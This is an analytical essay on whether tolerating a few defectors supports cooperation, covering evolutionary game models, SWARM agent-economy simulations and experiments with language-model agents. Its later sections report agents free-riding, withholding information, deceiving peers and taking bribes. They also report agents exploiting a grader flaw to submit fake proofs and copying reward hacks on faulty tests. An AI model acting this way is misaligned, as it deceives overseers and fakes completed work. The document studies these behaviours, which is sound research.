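Defectors can also arise because agents experiment. Tkadlec and colleagues simulated populations of 100 in which agents usually copied more successful players but sometimes picked a strategy at random. In one set of runs, agents could defect, cooperate unconditionally or play generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in ten. An agent that cooperated lost 70 per cent as much payoff as its partner gained.

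When agents switched at random less than about 0.4 per cent of the time, nearly everyone defected. When they switched at random between about 2.5 and 6 per cent of the time, most played generous tit-for-tat and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative. Checking does not reduce payoffs in the model, so the average payoff also reached about 90 per cent of its maximum. Random switching therefore made the agents much better off than they were without it, but not better off than they would be under full cooperation.

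The extra defectors only partly explain the high cooperation. Random switching also introduced generous tit-for-tat players into populations of defectors, where these players could help each other once there were enough of them. When Tkadlec and colleagues removed unconditional cooperation from the available strategies, cooperation was high even if agents rarely switched at random. So the population needed the extra defectors only because vigilant cooperators could drift into unconditional cooperation.

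When agents had a much wider range of strategies, the best rates of random switching were still only about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what agents could remember. Tkadlec and colleagues note that people in experiments also try new strategies fairly often. Some populations may therefore already have enough variety without anyone deliberately tolerating defectors.

Variety can promote cooperation without drift. In *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, McNamara, Barta and Houston (2004) modelled a game that lasts up to a fixed number of rounds but ends as soon as either partner defects. Each agent's strategy is the number of rounds it will cooperate before defecting. If everyone plans to cooperate for ten rounds, the best plan is to cooperate for nine and then defect. If everyone switches to nine, the best plan is eight, and so on until everyone defects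 immediately.

Variation can reverse this. The model's payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose a share *q* of agents would cooperate for ten rounds and the rest defect immediately. An agent that defects at once averages 1 + 4*q*. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects gets 32 from each cooperator and nothing from the rest, an average of 32*q*. The second strategy does better if *q* is above about 3.6 per cent. In the simulations, cooperation rose abruptly once mutation produced enough variety.

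The patient cooperators produce this result, so it is not further evidence that defectors are useful. With these payoffs, an agent gains by cooperating for one more round if more than a quarter of the partners still in the game would cooperate in both that round and the next. Partners who defected earlier don't affect this decision, because their games are already over.

A population might maintain its own mix of reliable and unreliable members. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then cooperates or defects. The first player can give up some of their payoff to see the second player's past decisions, which is worthwhile only if trustworthiness varies enough between individuals. When players could see two past decisions, one stable outcome contained some players who never cooperated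 when trusted and others who usually did. Players who trusted without looking benefited the first group, while those who looked benefited the second, and the resulting variation kept looking worthwhile.

But this trust doesn't necessarily benefit those who give it. In McNamara and colleagues' example, two players who trust and cooperate earn 0.77 each, while a player who never trusts always earns 0.56. The stable population contained both players who trusted and players who never did. If those who never trust persist because they earn as much as the rest, then the average player deciding whether to trust gains almost nothing from the cooperation, and most of the benefit goes to the players who receive the trust.

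### The joker effect

*The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) describes a public goods game in which saboteurs, called jokers, bring cooperation back. The game is played in randomly chosen groups of *n* players. Each cooperator pays 1 to produce a benefit of *r*, and defectors pay nothing. Jokers take no share of the benefit, and each does damage *d*, which the cooperators and defectors in the group share equally.

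If a group has *k* cooperators and *j* jokers, the payoffs are:

- defector: (rk − dj) / (n − j)
- cooperator: the defector's payoff minus 1
- joker: 0

In a large population, jokers create a cycle if *d* is above zero and

n > r > 1 + (n − 1)d

The condition n > r means that a cooperator in a group without jokers gets back less than it pays, so defectors can invade. The other inequality means that a lone cooperator among jokers earns more than they do. Take groups of five, with r = 3 and d = 0.4. The population moves through three states:

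| Population | Average payoff | Who can invade, and why |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | 2 | Defectors, because they save the cost of 1 and lose only 0.6 of the benefit |
| All defectors | 0 | Jokers, because they earn 0 while their damage pushes defectors below 0 |
| All jokers | 0 | Cooperators, because a lone cooperator earns 3 − 1 − 1.6 = 0.4 |

Jokers help cooperators by reducing the number of players who share the benefit. A cooperator grouped with four jokers keeps everything it produces, whereas one grouped with four defectors keeps only a fifth. The damage jokers do lets them displace defectors, and when Arenas and colleagues set it to zero, cooperators died out. With these values of *n* and *r*, damage above 0.5 per joker leaves a population of only jokers.

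The result is more cooperation but not much welfare. For the values in the table, there is a balance point with about 8 per cent cooperators, 51 per cent defectors and 41 per cent jokers. Everyone there earns 0 on average, as in a population of only defectors, because the damage cancels everything the cooperators produce. If agents switch types at random more than about 1 per cent of the time, the population settles near such a point.

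If agents switch less often, the population keeps cycling through the types. Cooperators are common only in short bursts, during which average earnings can rise towards 2, but earnings drop below zero when jokers spread among defectors. Arenas and colleagues tracked how common each type was, not average earnings over the whole cycle, so they did not establish how much the bursts add to those earnings. Even at best, the population does worse than one that could stay cooperative.

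Sabotage may also be unnecessary. Arenas and colleagues compare their model with earlier work by Hauert and others on "loners", who leave the game for a small, safe income elsewhere. Loners also give cooperators regular chances to return, without harming anyone. But the cycles they produce are less robust, and fade into a steady mixture when agents sometimes switch strategies at random.

### Keeping cooperators alert in other ways

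In most of these models, defectors help because they make vigilance worthwhile. Anything else that increases the benefit of vigilance, or makes it less burdensome, reduces the need for them. In the ten-round example, if checking a partner lowers an agent's payoff by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the necessary share of defectors falls from 2.2 to about 0.2 per cent. A few newcomers or failed experiments might supply that many. Test agents that only pretend to defect could also make checking worthwhile.

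Vigilance is useful against partners who would keep exploiting a cooperator, but not against a reliable partner who occasionally defects by mistake. Honest mistakes are therefore a poor substitute for defectors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can go on punishing each other for a long time. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, note that in an endless game, even rare mistakes halve what such a pair earns. Unconditional cooperators keep cooperating after a mistake, so mistakes can favour them even though they leave a population open to exploitation.

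Pal and colleagues propose a different solution, in which agents become vigilant only when they need to. Everyone normally cooperates unconditionally. If the number of defectors passes a threshold, a danger signal causes some cooperators to produce offspring with a "rescue" strategy that can resist defectors. The population is meant to return to unconditional cooperation once the invasion fails. This would avoid the harm done by permanent defectors, but the population would still need a way to detect the invasion. In the infinite-population version, unconditional cooperators did best in a stable mixture that still contained both rescuers and defectors.

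Jiborn argues that a community should also leave some room for undetected cheating. In the second model in *Partial Compliance*, people can help strangers, and anyone caught refusing to help an innocent person becomes "guilty" and loses help in the next round. The chance of getting caught varies from one meeting to the next. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 4 and raises the recipient's by 25, and that the chance of getting caught is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In one stable arrangement, people help the innocent only when that chance is at least 20 per cent, so they cheat in about a fifth of meetings, and about 2 per cent of people are guilty at any time. Vigilant cooperators refuse to help the guilty, which spares them the loss of 4, so they do better than people who help everyone.

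Jiborn concludes that perfect transparency would be undesirable, because it would remove the guilty and with them the reason for vigilance. But the community in this example gives up more than a fifth of its possible exchanges to keep 2 per cent of its members guilty. Jiborn suggests a less wasteful alternative, in which a few people experimenting with defection might stabilize this kind of cooperation, as they do between regular partners. If so, even a fully transparent community could keep enough guilty members to make vigilance worthwhile.

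All this assumes that the defectors stay few and that vigilant agents can contain them. Ibrahim (2022), in *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms*, simulated defectors that defect only under certain conditions. These defectors overcame cooperation based on kinship, spatial structure or punishment, and took over the population. Those mechanisms differ from checking a partner's record, but the result suggests that a few defectors may not stay few if they can adapt.

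There is little evidence from real animals. *Individual Differences in Foraging Strategies of Parasitic Sabre-Tooth Blennies* reports field observations and laboratory experiments on a reef fish that feeds on other fish. Victims can drive a blenny away by responding aggressively, which may also protect other potential victims and would make the response a public good. Individual blennies differed in how they chose where and whom to attack, so punishing some of them was more useful than punishing others. The researchers suggest that this variety might help stabilize punishment, as models with phenotypic defectors would predict, but they had not tested the idea. They also found that anthias, a fish that responds to the blennies, was always highly aggressive, which the models would still have to explain.

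## Simulated agent economies where mixed populations score higher

In most of the evolutionary models, defectors could keep cooperation going, but the population still earned less than under full cooperation. However, the website of SWARM, a software framework for simulating groups of interacting AI agents, reports that populations with only 20 per cent honest agents had 55 per cent higher welfare than fully honest ones. SWARM's developers call this the "Purity Paradox", but describe it as "a measurement artifact" that disappears once agents pay for enough of the harm they do to others.

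The way the framework calculates welfare supports that explanation. It adds up what the agents earn, so harm to anyone outside an interaction lowers the score only if it is deducted from the agents' earnings. Otherwise, a population can raise its score through many slightly profitable interactions that hurt everybody else.

### How the agents earn their score

SWARM's basic agents follow scripts. Honest agents work diligently at their tasks. Opportunistic agents do whatever benefits them most in the short run, deceptive agents build trust and then exploit it, and adversarial agents try to do damage. The honest agents are cooperators and the others are defectors, though the adversarial ones sabotage rather than free-ride.

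The software estimates how likely each interaction is to be beneficial. It combines signs such as progress on the task and the amount of rework into a score v̂ between −1 and 1, then converts that score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂))

By default, the pair gains 2 from a beneficial interaction. In a harmful one, the pair loses 1 and others lose 2. If an interaction is beneficial with probability p, the pair gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average and others lose 2(1 − p), so the net value is 5p − 3.

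The pair gains whenever *p* is above one third, but the population as a whole gains only when *p* is above 0.6. Between those values, agents profit from interactions that do more harm than good. An economy with many such interactions can outscore a better one:

| | 100 interactions at p = 0.8 | 250 interactions at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain to the pair | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Average loss to others | 0.40 | 0.90 |
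| Total earned by the agents | 140 | 162.5 |
| Total after subtracting harm to others | 100 | −62.5 |

Economists would not accept the third row as a measure of welfare. NSCC's textbook chapter *5.1 Externalities* distinguishes market surplus, which covers only private benefits and costs, from social surplus, which also subtracts the cost to outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues recommend judging multi-agent systems by welfare, but here a welfare score that omits the externality would rank the worse economy higher.

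### Counting the harm once

The framework has a setting, ρ, for the share of the harm that each party to an interaction must pay. Since there are two parties, their combined payoff is

(3p − 1) − 2ρ × 2(1 − p)

At ρ = 0, the score omits the harm. At ρ = 0.5, each party bears half of it, the expression becomes 5p − 3, and the score counts the harm once. SWARM's developers report that the paradox disappears at ρ = 0.5 and above, as expected if the missing harm caused it.

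In a study of 21 configurations, they also report that honesty does 43 per cent better under this pricing. The payoffs allow honest populations to be far behind on one measure and far ahead on the other. Honest agents average a *p* of about 0.74. Suppose that a mixed population averages 0.65 but has twice as many interactions. Its agents then earn 1.90 for every 1.23 earned by honest ones, a lead of 55 per cent. After subtracting the harm to others, the mixed population is worth 0.50 for every 0.71 from the honest one, which puts the honest population 42 per cent ahead. The 0.65 is a guess, and the match with the reported 43 per cent may be luck, but the example shows that the two results can describe the same simulations.

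Setting ρ above 0.5 creates the opposite error. At ρ = 1, both parties pay for the whole harm, so the score counts it twice. The developers varied ρ while keeping everything else the same:

| Share of the harm each party pays (ρ) | Welfare score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 262.1 |
| 0.1 | 229.2 |
| 0.3 | 163.2 |
| 0.5 | 97.3 |
| 0.7 | 31.4 |
| 1 | −67.5 |

The developers concluded that the economy is unsustainable at this level of harm if agents pay in full. However, the agents do the same things in every row, and only the scoring changes. The score falls linearly, by about 33 for each 0.1 added to ρ, while the average chance that an accepted interaction is harmful, which the developers call toxicity, stays at 0.315.

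These numbers suggest that the last row counts the harm twice. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average interaction earns the pair 1.055 and does 0.63 of harm to others. The score drops by 330 between the first row and the last. If the last row counts the harm twice, each interaction accounts for 1.26 of the drop, so there were about 260 interactions. Those would have earned the agents about 276, close to the reported 262, and taxes could explain the difference. If the last row counts the harm only once, there were about 520 interactions, which would have earned the agents about 550, far more than the reported figure.

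So the simulated economy was worth about 97, not 262 or −67. It did some good, though much less than its agents' earnings suggest.

### A high score from agents at the edge of the rules

The highest-scoring population in the developers' seven main scenarios had only two honest agents among its eight. Three others were cautious and dealt only with partners with clean records, and three were "threshold dancers", which aimed to behave just well enough to avoid being frozen out of the economy. This population scored 354.8, nearly twice the 181.4 of a baseline with three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver.

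Toxicity was also higher, at 0.353 against 0.300, and none of the runs met all of the developers' criteria for success. A rough estimate from these averages puts the threshold dancers' economy between 60 and 90 after subtracting the harm to others, compared with about 80 for the baseline. It also had eight agents to the baseline's five, so it probably did worse per agent. Its large lead came mostly from more business of lower quality.

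Deducting harm from the score can't correct every error in it, because *p* is only an estimate. Deceptive agents follow a script that makes their work look good while they make almost no real progress. If the software overestimates their *p*, it credits them with benefits they never produced and misses some of the harm. A population with many deceivers could therefore look better than it is, even at ρ = 0.5. The developers acknowledge that they have not calibrated these probabilities against human judgements.

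Each scenario fixes the number of agents of each type, and agents do not switch to whichever type earns more. A mix with a high or even perfect score might therefore be the best one, but the simulations do not test whether a population would keep that mix.

In a study of 11 scenarios by SWARM's developers, simulated economies survived with up to 37.5 per cent adversarial agents, although welfare declined once the share passed 20 per cent. When half or more of the agents were adversarial, all activity stopped within 14 rounds. The paradox therefore does not suggest that a population can function with 80 per cent saboteurs, and its non-honest majority was probably made up mostly of milder types.

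### Did strict governance cost 40 per cent of welfare?

The developers also reported that strict governance reduced welfare by 40 per cent, from 181.4 in the baseline to 108.5, without making the economy safer. Toxicity was 0.300 in both cases. Governance here means rules such as taxes, random audits and circuit breakers, which freeze an agent when its recent toxicity passes a threshold.

This sounds like strong evidence that enforcement can be wasteful. But the two scenarios differ in much more than their rules:

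| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Other agents | 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial |
| Pair's gain from a beneficial interaction | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pair's loss from a harmful interaction | 1 | 1.5 |
| Others' loss from a harmful interaction | 2 | 3 |
| Main rules | No tax, audits or circuit breaker | 10% tax, 25% chance of audit, circuit breaker at 0.35 |

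The population under strict governance had a smaller share of honest agents and included a saboteur. Its toxicity might have been much higher without the rules, in which case governance made the economy safer, but the comparison can't show whether it did. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cleaner design for a related question, in which researchers keep the game and group size fixed, change only the number of selfish strategies, and repeat each mixture 200 times.

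The SWARM developers' other experiments are more informative. Starting from the strict scenario, they changed one rule at a time.

| Change | Toxicity | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the transaction tax from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136.2 → 72.4 |
| Raise the chance of an audit from 0 to 50% | 0.299 → 0.300 | 111.9 → 106.7 |
| Lower the circuit breaker's threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147.0 → 108.5 |
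| Lower the threshold further, to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 108.5 → 38.2 |

The tax did not improve safety, and the score fell by almost half. However, the score subtracts taxes from the agents' payoffs without adding the revenue to anyone else's. A real tax, like a fine, is mostly a transfer, so some of this loss is another result of how the score is calculated. In a companion experiment, a 15 per cent tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0. This fall is almost exactly the size of the tax, though the developers attribute it to fewer interactions.

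Audits made hardly any difference to either measure. The developers suggest that audits might already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties were too weak. The first explanation can't be right, because toxicity was no higher without audits. The second may also be wrong. These agents mostly accept a penalty and carry on as before, a limitation the developers acknowledge, so even a severe penalty would not have deterred them.

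A circuit breaker can work on an agent that cannot be deterred, because it stops the agent from acting. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8 per cent and the score by 26 per cent, but it may have slightly increased welfare once harm to people or agents outside the interaction is counted. Subtracting that harm from the score leaves about 26 at the 0.80 threshold and 34 at 0.35, by a rough calculation that ignores fees and the small payoffs agents receive for reputation.

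At a threshold of 0.20, the breaker left the economy both poorer and more toxic, probably because it froze honest agents. Their average *p* of 0.74 corresponds to a toxicity of 0.26, which is already over the limit. This is an example of the harm done by punishing cooperators by mistake.

SWARM's developers also ran 42 simulations comparing seven mixtures of agents with and without governance. Governance reduced toxicity at every level of adversarial agents, by 0.071 on average, so it isn't generally true that governance brings no safety gain. But it lowered the welfare score overall. With no adversarial agents, governance reduced toxicity by 0.066 and the welfare score by 216, or 57.6 per cent. Rules this heavy look hard to justify in such a population, though the case against them could be weaker if the score, as calculated, omitted harm to outsiders or counted tax revenue as a loss.

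### Agents that respond to the rules

Charging agents for the harm they cause is meant to make them cause less of it. Scripted agents can't respond this way, so raising ρ charged them for more of the harm without reducing it. The developers also ran simulations with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions, and with agents that could improve their work after being rejected. Combining the adaptive threshold with full charges for harm cut toxicity by 34 per cent and raised the welfare score by 137 per cent, compared with a fixed threshold.

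The welfare figure comes from runs at ρ = 1. If these simulations subtracted the full harm from both parties' payoffs, as the main ones did, the score counted each reduction in harm twice and probably exaggerated the improvement. This double counting doesn't affect the fall in toxicity. If toxicity fell by the same proportion in the main simulation, from 0.315 to about 0.21, the net value of an average interaction would rise from 0.43 to 0.96, with the harm counted once. Most of that gain would go to the agents, because better interactions also give the pair higher payoffs.

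## Experiments with language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can imitate a cheater or argue with one, unlike the agents in SWARM's main simulations, which follow scripts. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. Researchers turn one into an agent by describing a situation to it and letting it answer with messages and moves.

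No experiment described here shows a group of live language-model agents doing better with some defectors than with full cooperation. The closest result comes from a game in which contributions beyond a threshold are wasted, but its players were strategies that language models had written in advance.

This is weaker evidence against useful defectors than it seems, because most of the experiments could not have found a benefit. To find one, researchers would have to vary the share of defectors, let the other agents respond, and choose a game in which a mixture can do better than full cooperation. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), for example, added persistent defectors to a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In this game, a cooperator and a defector together earn 5 and two cooperators earn 6, so no mixture could have done better than full cooperation.

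### One uncooperative agent in four

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had groups of four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents discussed how much to take, then each decided for itself. If they took too much, the stock ran out. In some groups, one agent followed a plan to exploit the others. A separate model wrote the plan beforehand and revised it after every round.

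Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds, while any uncooperative behaviour could bring collapse within one to seven. The first half of this is true of only two of the six models they tested:

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 120 → 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 120 → 48 |
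| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 58 → 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 51 → 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 20 → 20 |

The two GPT models already had perfect survival and no overfishing, so a defector could hardly have improved their results. The Llama and Mistral groups are more informative because they could have done much better. With a defector, none of them improved, and all but the weakest model's groups did worse.

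Still, the researchers tested only one share of defectors, one in four, and some of these defectors were extreme. The greedy agent was told, among other things, to empty the fishery as quickly as possible, which makes it closer to a saboteur than a free-rider. One of its plans was to take 25 units a round until nothing was left in round seven, for a total of 145, whereas a cooperator in a stable group collected 120 over the whole game. The other agents could object, but they couldn't fine or exclude anyone. In the conference version of the paper, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) also tested defences based on language models, which detected some of the behaviours and mostly missed others.

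Conversation can even help a defector. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) put one deceptive agent among three cooperative ones that had to keep a shared resource clean. When the agents could talk, the group's total payoff per round rose from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceiver's own payoff rose from 3.76 to 7.13, so the cooperators' average must have fallen from about 2.1 to 1.4. The deceiver's messages gave the cooperators reasons to keep cleaning the resource while it used the resource up. The deceiver was present in both conditions, so the higher total is a benefit of talking and isn't evidence that having a deceiver helps the group.

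An enforcer may not stop free-riding if it takes bribes. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a leader could fine agents who contributed too little to a joint project, and agents could offer the leader points. The average fine for a free-rider ranged from 1.3 to 6.5 points, depending on the leader's instructions. Offering the leader one point cut the average to between 0.2 and 1.2, even though everyone could see the leader's dealings. Harsher punishment didn't reliably protect the group either, because the fines added to the losses from lower contributions.

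### Free-riding and punishment in public goods games

In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the agents could punish free-riders themselves. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. It then chose how many tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away from it.

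The researchers ran these games between January and March 2025, so the models are old. Four were conventional: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. None of these ever free-rode, which was defined as contributing a quarter of its tokens or less. The others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among these, o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview did so 51 per cent in its single run. The prompts set no goal, but o1-mini often reasoned that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff.

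Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. That seems right, but reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to free-riding either. A third reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at its medium setting and mostly contributed about half its tokens.

These games could not have shown a benefit from free-riding, because every contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. Agents earn 52 each if they all contribute everything and 40 if none contribute anything. GPT-4o contributed much less than Llama and earned slightly more, but only because of punishment. The third column below shows what each model would have earned without punishment, calculated as 40 plus 0.6 per token contributed.

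| Model | Average contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment destroys four tokens, so the gap between the last two columns must be the tokens lost to punishment. GPT-4o almost never punished and lost almost nothing, while Llama lost more than a third of what its contributions had added. As in many of the human experiments, punishment used up some of the gains from cooperation.

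*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) followed cooperation over ten generations, using three models released in 2024. Twelve agents took turns deciding how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors could see how their partner had treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

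Cooperation tended to rise among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fall among GPT-4o agents, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in between. In each model's best run, generous agents were more likely to survive than stingy ones in six generations with Claude but only two with GPT-4o. Claude agents seem to have rewarded generosity enough to make it advantageous. They also used costly punishment, when it was available, to increase cooperation, which the other models failed to do. But each group contained a single model, and the experiment did not control the share of defectors. Every donation also increased the group's total, so full cooperation was again bound to be best.

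Some agents withhold help even when they gain nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's revenue. Each agent needed information that others held, and sending it carried no penalty. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as perfect cooperators would have, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. When a program answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it was capable of completing the tasks when it received the information.

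The reverse test is harder to interpret. When the program sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3-mini fell to 17 per cent, although it had answered 95 per cent of its peers' requests in ordinary play. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how it behaved. Small payments for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information, which suggests that at least part of this defection is cheap to remove.

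### When extra contributions are wasted

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* comes closest to showing a benefit from defection. The researchers asked three models to write strategies, half of them for an agent that cares about the group and half for a selfish one. They then had the strategies play each other in every possible mixture. The strategies could respond to how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

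In an ordinary public goods game, the models' groups did worse as the selfish share grew. In another game, however, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were selfish. There, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. For a group of 64, the payoffs in one round are:

| Contributors | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 2.5 |
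| 31 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 1.0 |

The strategies written for the good of the group contributed more often than necessary, and the selfish ones reduced some of that waste. This is the volunteer's dilemma with more volunteers. Assigning the work would again do better than relying on selfish members, but these agents couldn't communicate.

The best mix is also risky, because the average payoff falls by four fifths if one contributor too many drops out. Populations don't stay at that mix either. When simulated users copied whichever type of agent earned more, only 9 per cent of agents in groups of 64 still had strategies written for the good of the group. Welfare settled at 23 per cent on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, slightly below the 24 per cent it would have reached if everyone had defected in every round.

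Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a similar game with live agents and did vary the mixture. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. The researchers paired five models in every combination, with one to five players from one model and the rest from the other, and ran 1,500 of these mixed games.

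Some models contributed far too much. Groups of Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards, and lost 80 per cent of the payoff they could have had. When five of the six players were Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units instead of its usual 20 or so. Five Groks would normally fill the pool by themselves, so the units Luna kept by free-riding were probably a pure gain to the group. The group would gain much more, though, if Grok stopped contributing once the pool was full.

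Withholding the same small amount was disastrous in a different group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly 2 units per round, just enough to reach the target if everyone does it. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Geminis always reached the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If *p* is 0.9 and a group misses by 2 units, its members can expect to keep about 12 units in total instead of 120. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually paid slightly more than its share, about 125 units per group, so its groups could still reach the target with a Qwen among them.

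At low risk, nobody gains by contributing. When *p* is 0.1, players who pay nothing expect to keep 36 units each, compared with 20 if they all pay their share. Four of the five models contributed even when *p* was zero and the pool protected nothing. An agent that refuses to contribute in that case makes the group better off, but it's hard to call that defection, since the contributions produce no benefit to share.

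Whether copying spread defection depended on the number of groups. Within a single group, the player who pays least always earns most, so imitation favoured Qwen. At *p* = 0.9, groups chosen this way would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 agents forming many random groups, losses from failed groups lowered Qwen's earnings, and imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

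### How cheating spreads by imitation

Agents that can read each other's work may copy each other's methods as well as how generous they are. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Google DeepMind published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told not to cheat. The agents could send messages, post on a public board and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

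The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had solved 37 problems honestly after about an hour, when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its fraudulent proofs went into the library, where other agents studied them. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitating | 9% |
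| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Honest work could go unrewarded under the rules, because each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof. While one agent worked on a real proof, another could submit a fake one and close the problem. Some agents also saw that the cheaters had gone unpunished, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

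The objectors warned their peers, staged boycotts and reported the flaw, but these efforts failed. According to the researchers, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 472*, nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it.

Cheating nearly doubled the number of accepted proofs, but that number overstated the group's output because it included fakes. The fakes also stopped honest agents from getting credit for real proofs. Even if the cheats did some good by exposing the flaw, agents could expose it without cheating. At least one confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and reported it.

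The case study was observational and did not control how many agents cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled this number in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to tailor the code to the test.

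Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, the first cheat they saw had the largest effect, raising the rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and seeing three raised it to 100. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

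Catching the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat gives other agents both a method that works and a kind of permission, and that rejecting the cheat takes away only the permission.

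This is a problem for the idea that a few defectors keep cooperators alert. In the evolutionary models, vigilant cooperators refuse to help a defector, but many of these agents copied it instead. Tolerating a few visible defectors may therefore let defection spread.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned others early. When the record did not show whether a teammate's cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. After three further rounds, 30 per cent of the agents were cheating when the honest agents planted among them stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

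Vaid varied the number of defectors and let the other agents respond, but measured only how many agents cheated. Cheating meant writing code to satisfy a faulty test. Such code is no use to anyone, so the experiments could not have found a benefit from tolerating defectors.

### Too many agents doing the same thing

There is better evidence that a group can suffer because its members are too alike. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve only some of them at a time, as when several cars need the same few charging points. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If demand was within capacity, those that tried gained a point and those that held back lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

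Suppose seven agents share a resource with a capacity of three. They all lose if everyone tries to use it, which overloads it, or if everyone holds back, which leaves it idle. If three try and four hold back, at least three agents win. An agent therefore gains by doing the opposite of what most others do, as in the snowdrift game.

But neither choice in Johnson's game is defection. Both actions carry the same reward and penalty, and neither breaks a rule or withholds a contribution. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, the driver who stays in the car benefits from another's work. Johnson's game requires members of the group to act differently, but it doesn't matter which member takes which action.

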